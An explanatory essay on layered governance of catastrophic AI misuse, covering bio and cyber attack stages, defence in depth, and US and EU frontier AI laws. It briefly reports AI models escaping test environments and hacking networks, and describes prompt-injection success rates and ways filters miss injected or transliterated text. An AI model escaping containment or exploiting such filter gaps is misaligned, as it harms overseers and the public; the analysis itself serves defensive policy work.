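# Layered governance of AI misuse: what each layer covers and what falls between them

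## What catastrophic misuse is and where it can be stopped

AI misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Much of it is ordinary crime, such as the scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery listed in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Misuse is catastrophic when the harm is mass death or damage to a whole country or the world. The usual concerns are biological, chemical and large cyber attacks.

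Legislatures, AI companies, research funders, banks, police and health services can each hinder some attackers at some stage of an attempt to use AI for mass harm, but none can hinder every attacker at every stage, so people who work on the problem talk about layers. A layer is a set of measures, run by one kind of institution, that can stop or limit misuse at certain stages. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Steph Guerra (2026) argues for building a layered defence before AI-enabled biological weapons become an undeniable capability.

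### Misuse, dual use and uplift

The definition covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes malfunctions and accidents. Guerra mentions that in the summer of 2026 several AI models escaped their test environments and hacked other networks. This was serious, but it was a malfunction because nobody had set out to break into those networks. Accidents can come from what GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* calls "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who handle dangerous material at the margins of the usual safety rules with benign or ambiguous intent. The threat of punishment does little to prevent a hobbyist's carelessness. Better laboratory safety may help with that, and also against some deliberate attackers.

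Dual use describes knowledge, tools or research that serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Harvard's Belfer Center applies the term to the whole chain of frontier AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing. In August 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the company had kept protein design and other research biology capabilities out of general access in its most capable model, since the skills that speed up therapies could also help someone develop a weapon. A flat ban on the capability would therefore hold back a lot of medicine. Most alternatives try to sort users or purposes, but any such method will turn away some honest researchers and let some dishonest ones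 through.

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other means available to them. It depends on the person's starting point as much as on the model. An explanation that a virologist could have written from memory gives the virologist no uplift but may give a novice a good deal. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, points out that much of what a chatbot offers about laboratory work was already available in scientific papers, online guides and videos. An alarming answer therefore does not always provide uplift. But a model can take over part of the work of finding the right paper, understanding it and working out why an experiment failed. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a think-tank study, judged AI's effect on biological risk to be marginal so far. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo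 Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) later cited controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a frontier model, though this does not show that they could have carried out those plans.

### How large a catastrophe is

There is no agreed threshold at which misuse becomes catastrophic. California's frontier AI statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York first set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It later amended its law to use California's definition, according to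 Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, set a far higher threshold in a study published in August 2026. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the study covers only events of roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse. CNAS puts the pandemic's toll at nearly 29 million deaths. If scale means deaths, RAND's threshold is about 290 million, almost six million times the number in California's law. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes a 2025 exercise for senior leaders in which an extremist group used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. By that measure, the fictional pandemic would be too small for RAND's study.

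Both thresholds suit their purposes. A statute has to tell companies when their duties begin, and 290 million deaths would be too high a threshold for that. RAND's analysts were designing a national defence against the very worst cases. But a claim that a measure "covers catastrophic risk" means little unless it is clear which threshold is meant. Batalis makes a related point about biological risk in general, arguing that without a clear account of which outcomes count, it is hard to rank threats or test safeguards against them.

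California's definition also depends on how the harm comes about. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model conducts it with no meaningful human oversight, so a gang that closely directs a model through a billion-dollar attack appears to fall outside the definition. The statute also excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift, but it leaves unclear whether a model's output is "substantially similar" to public information when the model combines scattered public facts and fits them to one person's failed experiment.

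### The stages of an attack

A biological attack has roughly six stages:

1. Intent: a person or group decides to seek a biological weapon.
2. Knowledge: they work out a plan, which may include altering a known pathogen or toxin.
3. Materials: they obtain the biological material and equipment that the plan calls for.
4. Production: they make the agent and put it into a usable form.
5. Release: they expose people to it.
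6. Spread: if the agent is contagious, infected people pass it on to others whom the attackers never reached.

This condenses the pathway in Batalis, which draws its main boundary between planning, which includes design, and physical execution. Real attempts are messier than the list because experiments fail and people go back to the plan or order something else. Each return gives somebody another chance to notice them. CNAS singles out AI's emerging ability to help troubleshoot experiments, which is worrying partly because it could reduce the number of returns.

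AI affects the six stages unevenly. Chatbots help most directly with knowledge. Biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or organisms, help with planning when it involves new designs. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, could take over some of the skilled manual work in production. ScholarPeer reports that RAND researchers think AI might lower motivational barriers as well as technical and operational ones, in which case it would also affect the intent stage.

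Spread from person to person separates a terrible attack from a catastrophe on RAND's scale. Guerra notes that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks used substances such as anthrax or ricin, which harmed dozens of people at a time but did not spread between them. The harm from a contagious agent has no such limit. In August 2026 scientists reported in *Science* that trained AI models could design novel viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, and the work took elite scientists with well-equipped laboratories and hundreds of designs to test. Guerra wrote a month later that AI models could not yet design viruses that infect humans. However, an attacker doesn't need a novel virus if an existing one would work.

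A large cyber attack has different stages. The attackers choose a target whose failure would hurt many people, such as a power grid, a payment system or a hospital network. They get in, and may stay hidden for a long time while they extend their access. Then they disrupt the target by shutting systems down, corrupting data or damaging the equipment that the systems control. The last stage is recovery, which is mostly the defenders' work. The speed of repair decides much of the harm, because a power cut that is a nuisance for two hours could kill people if it lasts several weeks.

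No step in that sequence requires a delivery of biological material. Attackers can also try many targets at once from another country, and they lose little if an attempt fails. The evidence on AI also differs. For biology, it comes mainly from tests and laboratory demonstrations. For cyber attacks, Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. Such use falls short of causing a national disaster, but it does mean that AI has helped real attackers.

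### Four attackers

RAND researchers sorted would-be biological attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with scientific capabilities close to those of the United States. Four broader types are enough to discuss both biological and cyber attacks: a lone novice, a small trained group, a criminal organisation and a state programme. Each type lacks different things, so AI could help each in different ways.

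The lone novice has the intent but lacks scientific knowledge, practical experience and colleagues to catch mistakes. AI could give this person ongoing advice, and in a cyber attack it could do some of the technical work itself. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. However, a novice with an excellent plan still needs a laboratory, materials and the practical skill to make them work, and could fail at several points.

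A small trained group has a few people with relevant education or laboratory experience, and some money. It may be competent at one stage and have nobody who understands the next. Terrorists and apocalyptic groups have attempted biological attacks with limited success, which CNAS attributes to the difficulty of building and using such weapons. AI could supply the missing expertise. A given amount of AI help arguably helps this group most, because its members can already carry out much of the advice they get.

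Criminal organisations have more money, suppliers and practice at hiding transactions than other non-state attackers, and many have capable hackers. They usually have no reason to kill on a large scale, since mass death earns nothing and would make them a priority for police everywhere. They are more likely to cause a catastrophe through extortion that does more damage than they intended, for instance by attacking a company whose systems turn out to support half a country's hospitals. AI could let them attack more targets, faster and with fewer skilled people. They might also sell materials or access to someone with worse aims.

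State programmes have nearly all the scientists, laboratories and time they need, but they have lacked a biological weapon they can control. A contagious agent may spread back to the country that released it, and CNAS argues that such unwieldiness and imprecision make large-scale state attacks unlikely in the near term. AI might in theory make these weapons more precise, which would weaken one of the main reasons for restraint, though the same study calls that prospect speculative. Cyber weapons are easier to aim, so states have less of this problem with them.

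The types also shift over time. According to another Belfer Center report, AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors capabilities that only state-sponsored programmes used to have. Small groups may therefore lack less in a few years than they do now.

### Seven layers and a checkpoint

Law prohibits certain acts, places duties on AI developers and settles who pays for harm. Evaluation means testing models, ideally before release, to find out what dangerous things they can do. Hosted safeguards are the filters, records and account bans that a provider can apply while a model runs on the provider's computers. Research oversight means that funders, institutions and government agencies review dangerous experiments and tools. Financial controls let banks, governments and insurers cut off an attacker's money or notice how the attacker is spending it. Detection is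 the search for an attempt under way, or for an outbreak or intrusion that has already begun. Response covers everything that limits the damage afterwards, from vaccines and treatment to the repair of computer systems.

Synthesis screening is another control, applied when a biological plan becomes physical. Companies that sell DNA and RNA check the order and the customer before they make the material. Under the mandatory version Guerra describes, sellers would have to verify that the customer is a legitimate researcher, record every order and compare it with a list of known dangerous sequences. Screening is attractive because it doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. But people who can culture biological material themselves don't need a supplier, and cyber attacks have no equivalent checkpoint.

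### Four questions about reach

A layer's reach is the set of actors, stages, places and times on which it can act. Reach is separate from how well the layer works. A provider's classifier (a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the forbidden ones) could be flawless and still have no effect on a person who runs a downloaded model at home. Four questions determine a layer's reach.

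Layers of governance differ in which actors they cover and at which stage of misuse they act. Most US research oversight depends on federal funding, as Batalis notes, so a privately funded laboratory can fall outside much of it. A filter on a chatbot can interrupt planning, but it does not help once the attackers have what they need.

The jurisdictions a layer covers matter because models, money and pathogens cross borders and laws mostly don't. ScholarPeer reports that several of the defences in RAND's portfolio weaken if the United States acts alone. Guerra likewise argues, chiefly with China in mind, that access controls and early warning are weaker if they cover only half the globe.

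For most layers, the easiest of the four questions is whether the layer acts before or after harm. Response is an exception. Doctors and vaccine makers act after a release, but their work can also affect intent, because an attacker who expects them to contain an outbreak quickly has less reason to start one. This is called deterrence by denial. It requires governments to show publicly, during ordinary outbreaks, that they can respond fast, and it requires an attacker who weighs the odds. RAND's analysts found that some attackers, including ideologically driven groups, are hard to deter, and for those, disrupting the attempt before release has a better chance of working.

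## How separate layers combine

Relying on several layers at once is usually called defence in depth. The hope is that an attempt that gets past one layer will run into another. How well this works depends on whether the layers tend to fail together and whether they cover different routes to the same harm.

### From trenches to Swiss cheese

During the First World War, French and German armies dug connected trenches and strong points behind the front line, so that an enemy who broke through would meet more defences. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the idea from there to the early plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Engineers at Hanford feared an explosive release of radiation, so they set up "lines of defense" that included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a last-resort shutdown device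 that would have destroyed the reactor. The term "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared at Hanford in 1958. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

Seaborg meant both preventing accidents and containing the radioactive material if one happened anyway. In a 1957 report quoted by the NRC (2016), the Commission had already reasoned that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two more lines of defence also failed. *Risk Informed and Performance Based Evaluation of Defense-in-depth* (Wallace, Fleming and Afzali, 2018) cites a later NRC definition, under which the layers must be independent and redundant so that nobody relies exclusively on one, however robust. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that people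 have used and defined the term "defence in depth" inconsistently.

The best-known picture of the idea comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts how he and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched an early version in 1987, with Wreathall drawing overlapping planes and Reason adding the holes. Rob Lee later suggested slices of Swiss cheese. In *Human error* (Reason, 2000), each slice is a defence, and the holes are weaknesses that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

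Reason traced the holes to two causes. Active failures are mistakes and violations by people on the spot, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-writers build in, sometimes years before anything goes wrong. In the control of AI misuse, a tired reviewer's approval of a suspicious order would be an active failure, and a legal exemption for a whole class of laboratories would be a latent condition. Reason thought it better to target latent conditions because people can find and fix them before an accident, although an attacker can find them too.

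The Swiss cheese model is hard to apply to misuse mainly because its holes line up by chance, whereas an attacker may spend months looking for a gap. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the model as drawing attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. *Hot cheese* mentions other complaints, that the model is too simple and static, but Larouzee and Le Coze defend it against such critics as a still useful view of whole systems.

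### Prevention, response and resilience

In 2020 three Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided defences by when they act. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes it less likely to grow to a global scale. Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

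p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Each of the last two is conditional: g applies only to catastrophes that have started, and e only to those that have become global.

Halving any one of the three probabilities in the formula halves the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%. Cutting c by five percentage points halves the total risk, while cutting g by five points lowers it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability the available money can halve the most times. Some are nearly impossible to halve. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so the money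 would do more if spent on prevention or resilience.

For catastrophes short of extinction, the first two factors, prevention and response, matter most. Law, evaluation, hosted safeguards, research oversight, financial controls and synthesis screening belong mainly to prevention. Detection is part of prevention if it finds the plot, and part of response if it finds the outbreak.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends defence in depth for general-purpose AI and compares it to the control of infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they reduce infections substantially. The report's layers extend beyond the AI model to measures such as controls on laboratory reagents. A few months earlier, an *International AI Safety Report* update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) arranged the layers along a model's life: training, safeguards in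 the product, monitoring after deployment and, finally, societal resilience. "Resilience" here includes resisting and recovering from any AI-related harm, so it covers much of what the Oxford researchers call response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports including this layer on the grounds that frontier AI will probably cause some incidents even with safeguards in place.

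### The product formula

Suppose an attacker has to get past every one of several layers. Let m1 be the probability that the first layer misses an attempt, m2 the probability that the second does, and so on. If the layers fail independently, so that knowing one has failed gives no information about the others, the probability that an attempt passes all n of them is

m1 × m2 × ... × mn

If two layers each miss 10% of attempts and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if they always fail in the same cases, their combined failure rate is still 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

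Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. The formula that always holds uses conditional probabilities, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do:

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed) × ...

Two layers that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss 1% if their failures were independent. But if the second layer misses 60% of the attempts that get past the first, together they miss 6%.

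### Why layers fail together

A common-cause failure is a single weakness that makes several layers fail together. For example, two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same content. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of Telugu written in another script. If the filter on requests cannot read it, the filter on answers probably can't either. Some supposed layers aren't separate at all. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) counts a language model as one layer even after extra safety training, which may reduce the model's weaknesses but doesn't add a second layer.

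Separate institutions can also share weaknesses, for instance by using the same list of dangerous sequences or the same identity check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people have to investigate whether checks are independent and cannot infer it from the number of checks or institutions. Recovery plans, for example, may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. An outside shock can also weaken defences that have nothing obvious in common. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra traffic to the airport where they collided, which became too congested to keep taxiing and departing planes on separate routes.

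Layers can fail together even when they share no component, because attackers differ in skill. In a hypothetical case, clumsy attackers make 90% of attempts and skilled ones make 10%. Each of two layers misses 5% of the clumsy attempts and 55% of the skilled ones, or 10% overall. Even if the layers work independently on any given attacker, together they miss 3.25% of attempts, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. The first layer stops most of the clumsy attempts, so the second misses about a third of what reaches it. A test of the second layer on a fresh sample of attempts would therefore make it look much better than it is in use.

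Attackers also learn from failed attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model text designed to bypass its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per try would produce that result. In practice, people change their approach after each failure, so later tries may be better than the first. A layer that leads to a closed account or an arrest can limit the number of tries, whereas a filter that only refuses lets the attacker try again.

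### Strength and reach

All the formulas so far assume that each layer has a chance to stop every attempt, which is often not the case. A layer's strength is the share of attempts it stops among those it has a chance to stop.

In an invented example, attackers spread their attempts evenly over many routes to some catastrophic harm. One layer covers 60% of the routes and stops 95% of the attempts there. The 40% of attempts on uncovered routes all get through, as do 5% of the other 60%, which is 3% of the total, so the layer misses 43% of attempts overall.

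If a second layer, equally strong and fully independent of the first, covers the same routes, the two together miss only 0.25% of attempts on those routes. The other 40% of routes remain uncovered, so the overall miss rate falls only to about 40%. If the second layer covers those remaining routes instead, every route has one layer and the overall miss rate falls to 5%.

Attackers who know the defences won't spread their attempts evenly. They will take the easiest route, and then the weakest route decides the outcome:

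| Arrangement (invented figures) | Missed if attempts are spread evenly | Missed if attackers choose the route |
|---|---|---|
| One layer on 60% of routes | 43% | 100% |
| Two layers on the same 60% | about 40% | 100% |
| One layer on the 60%, another on the other 40% | 5% | 5% |

Even a perfect layer covering 99% of the routes would stop none of the attackers who know about the gap if the remaining 1% were equally easy to use. Not all attackers know about it. If half do and the other half choose routes blindly, the single layer misses about 72% of attempts.

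Routes also differ in difficulty, which makes partial coverage more useful than the table suggests. If an attack along a covered route would work 30% of the time without interference, a layer that stops 95% of attempts lowers this to 1.5%. A harder, uncovered route that works only 2% of the time is then the attacker's best choice. The layer has still cut the risk from 30% to 2%, but strengthening it would not reduce the risk further, since the remaining risk comes from the route it doesn't cover.

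Darapaneni and colleagues show the effect of limited reach in a simulation of an office AI assistant, using assumed detection rates. When a user types in a malicious instruction, the attack succeeds 40% of the time against the model alone and 6% of the time with filters on requests and answers. When the instruction is hidden in a document that the assistant reads, it rarely passes through the request filter, so adding that filter lowers the success rate only from 80% to 76%. The rate falls to 4.2% only after they also add the answer filter and a separate model that reads untrusted documents and has no permissions of its own.

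### Objections to layering

People who can count on other layers may take less care of their own. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* describes such a case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the plant run with a known safety problem because it judged that an accident involving the problem was unlikely or that a backup would probably limit the damage. This would have been reasonable for one problem, but the plant had two at once.

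Extra layers may also blur responsibility. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that more guards could reduce security. An added guard might introduce a common weakness, for example by secretly helping the attackers. Guards might also do less because they expect colleagues to do the work, or the facility might take more risks because it seems safer. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of these three mechanisms.

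Reason's answer to complacency was for organisations to expect errors and rehearse failures constantly, as aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants with unusually few accidents do. I think this is a good answer for one organisation, but it is harder to apply to AI misuse, because an AI company, a DNA seller and a bank have no common management, and each may assume that another will catch the attacker. Somebody would have to track the known gaps in all the layers and test whether an attempt that gets past one layer meets another.

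Adding layers also blocks more honest users. In the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, the filters on requests and answers block 4.9% of legitimate requests. These errors add up across layers. If researchers have to pass five independent checks that each wrongly reject 2% of honest people, almost 10% of honest people fail at least one. Since attackers are very rare, nearly everyone turned away could be innocent. The usual remedy is to apply stricter checks to riskier activities. The NRC's 2000 advisory letter, *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities*, states that regulators can grade such measures according to the risk of the activity. This spares most users but gives attackers a reason to make their work look low-risk.

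With a fixed budget, a government might be able to afford either one control that misses 1% of attempts or four weaker ones that each miss 40%. Even if the four were fully independent, together they would miss about 2.6%, and any shared weakness would raise that figure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that one strong control can be a better use of a limited budget than several weak ones. The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, so a large budget should eventually be spread across all the layers, but a small one may run out before a second layer becomes worth buying.

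### When a single chokepoint is better

One strong control beats several weaker ones when every practical route passes through it, when it can recognise the attack, and when attackers cannot easily get round it. In a simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, the model and both filters let through every request for a document the user had no right to see. Spending more on filters would not have helped against this attack, but checking permissions for each document cut the share of requests that got through to 2%.

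Removing the hazard can be better still. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises AI developers for paying too little attention to designs in which the dangerous condition never arises. For misuse, this could mean leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this promising, especially against complex harms such as help with weapons, but developers can't easily be sure they have removed everything.

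One bribed employee or software error at a chokepoint may open every route at once. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable technique can deserve priority if it fails in different circumstances from the others. By the same reasoning, a mediocre second layer behind a chokepoint could be worth more than a better copy of the first if it works in a different way. Synthesis screening is fairly close to a chokepoint for biological attacks that depend on bought DNA, but extra money may do more good if spent on guarding the routes around it than on stricter screening.

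## Law: prohibitions, duties on developers and liability

An attacker who gets around a DNA seller's screening is still committing a crime. Criminal law covers everyone in a country, whichever AI model or supplier they use, so it applies more widely than any filter or customer check, but police can enforce it only if they find out about the plot and gather evidence. Legislatures have recently added duties for the companies that develop the most capable models, and courts can order a company to pay damages or change its practices after harm has occurred.

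### Prohibitions on the attacker

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in a similar way. Both treaties bind governments, which must outlaw the same conduct by people on their territory. Some countries have never joined. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, covers part of that gap because it requires every UN member to criminalise attempts by non-state groups to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials. But each country writes and enforces its own laws, and the committee that monitors progress cannot punish a government for doing little.

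In practice, governments enforce prohibitions on misuse through national statutes. In the United States, anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempts or conspires to do so, can go to prison for life. A lesser offence covers possession of an agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, so prosecutors can sometimes act without proving a plan to attack. The main federal computer-crime statute covers attempts and conspiracies as well as completed break-ins.

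Attempt and conspiracy offences let police arrest people long before anyone gets hurt. To prove an attempt, prosecutors generally need to show intent and a substantial step towards the crime. To prove a conspiracy, they need to show an agreement and often some act to further it. A small group may therefore commit a crime while still planning, but a lone novice who has only asked a chatbot about pathogens probably has not committed one.

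Making sarin was not yet a crime in Japan when police found traces of it near a compound of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo, months before the group attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. This was only one of the reasons police held back. Parliament outlawed making sarin that April. In 2018, by contrast, German police arrested a man in Cologne who had produced ricin at home but had not yet used it. A court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

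Criminal law is nearly useless against state programmes, so restraining them falls to treaties. The chemical weapons treaty has an inspectorate, which visits declared plants and oversaw the destruction of all stockpiles declared by member states, completed in 2023. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose defence and trade secrets.

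That argument has some force, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can regrow a destroyed stock from a tiny sample. Even chemical inspections have failed, most obviously in Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. But with no inspections at all, a state could develop a usable biological weapon without having to show anyone its laboratories. A government that suspects a rival also has no agreed way to check, which gives it a reason to keep its own "defensive" research close to weapons development. AI could make this worse if it lets a small team in an ordinary-looking building do work that used to need a large complex.

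For cyber attacks, the closest equivalent is the Budapest Convention of 2001, whose members agree to outlaw computer break-ins and help one another investigate them. Russia and China have not joined, so a hacker working from either country runs little risk of arrest on an American indictment unless they travel abroad.

### Duties on developers

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which share a template. They define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

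In early December 2026, only California's law was in force. New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Its registration and whistleblower rules also start on January 1, 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and begin audits.

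California's statute, in the copy held by AGORA, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, whether outsiders help with testing, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

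A frontier developer below the revenue line has fewer duties. It must report critical safety incidents, refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. But the clause on civil penalties applies only to large developers.

New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers. Illinois adds an annual audit by a third party with no financial interest in the company. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the act, so a good report does not mean the company's models are safe.

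The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties apply to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The duties took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing fines in August 2026.

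Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Most leading Western developers signed at least that chapter, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

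| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or designation |
| Company size for full duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | No minimum |
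| Publication | Framework; risk summaries for each model | Same | Same, plus audit report | Under the code, summaries where these help reduce risk; full documents go to the regulator |
| Testing | By the company's own published method | Same | Same | Evaluation required, including adversarial tests |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 if imminent | 72 hours; 24 if imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
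| Independent check | Optional | Optional | Annual compliance audit | Not in the Act; the code usually expects outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ even more than they appear to in the table. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's $1 million cap for a single violation. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change such a company's plans, though the publicity might.

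For misuse, the most important gap is in the definition of a reportable incident. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A company that catches a user extracting expert help with a biological weapon, and closes the account before any harm occurs, therefore appears to have nothing to report. The same appears true of a company whose weights have just been stolen, although the thieves could use their copy for years. Illinois uses the same definition. The EU's code handles theft better, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach that includes the loss of weights.

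Staff can fill part of this gap by reporting dangers. California protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar rules, but New York's law does not.

### Liability after harm

The state frontier laws cap their penalties, and in New York and Illinois private citizens cannot sue under them. Victims must turn to older law, mainly negligence. They have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this caused their injury, and that they suffered damage the law recognises.

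Causation is the hardest of these to prove when someone else did the harm. If a group releases a toxin after months of advice from a chatbot, a survivor who sues the chatbot's developer has to prove uplift, meaning that the advice made a difference. The claim may fail if the group could have got the same help from a textbook. The group's own decision to kill is another obstacle, because courts often hold that a third party's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The developer's own publications could help the survivor here, since a company that has published a framework about biological misuse will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such misuse.

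Under product liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but must show that a product was defective. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are a product or a service. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) follows this question through a case about a teenager's suicide. In many states, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must also describe a feasible safer one. The National Law Review notes that developers may respond to such a challenge by arguing that no specific piece of programming produced the harmful answer. A plaintiff could reply that leaving out a filter is an ordinary design choice.

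People can mostly bring private negligence claims only after someone has been harmed, because risk alone is not enough to sue over. When a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had better safeguards, the judge found that he lacked standing (Midpage, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

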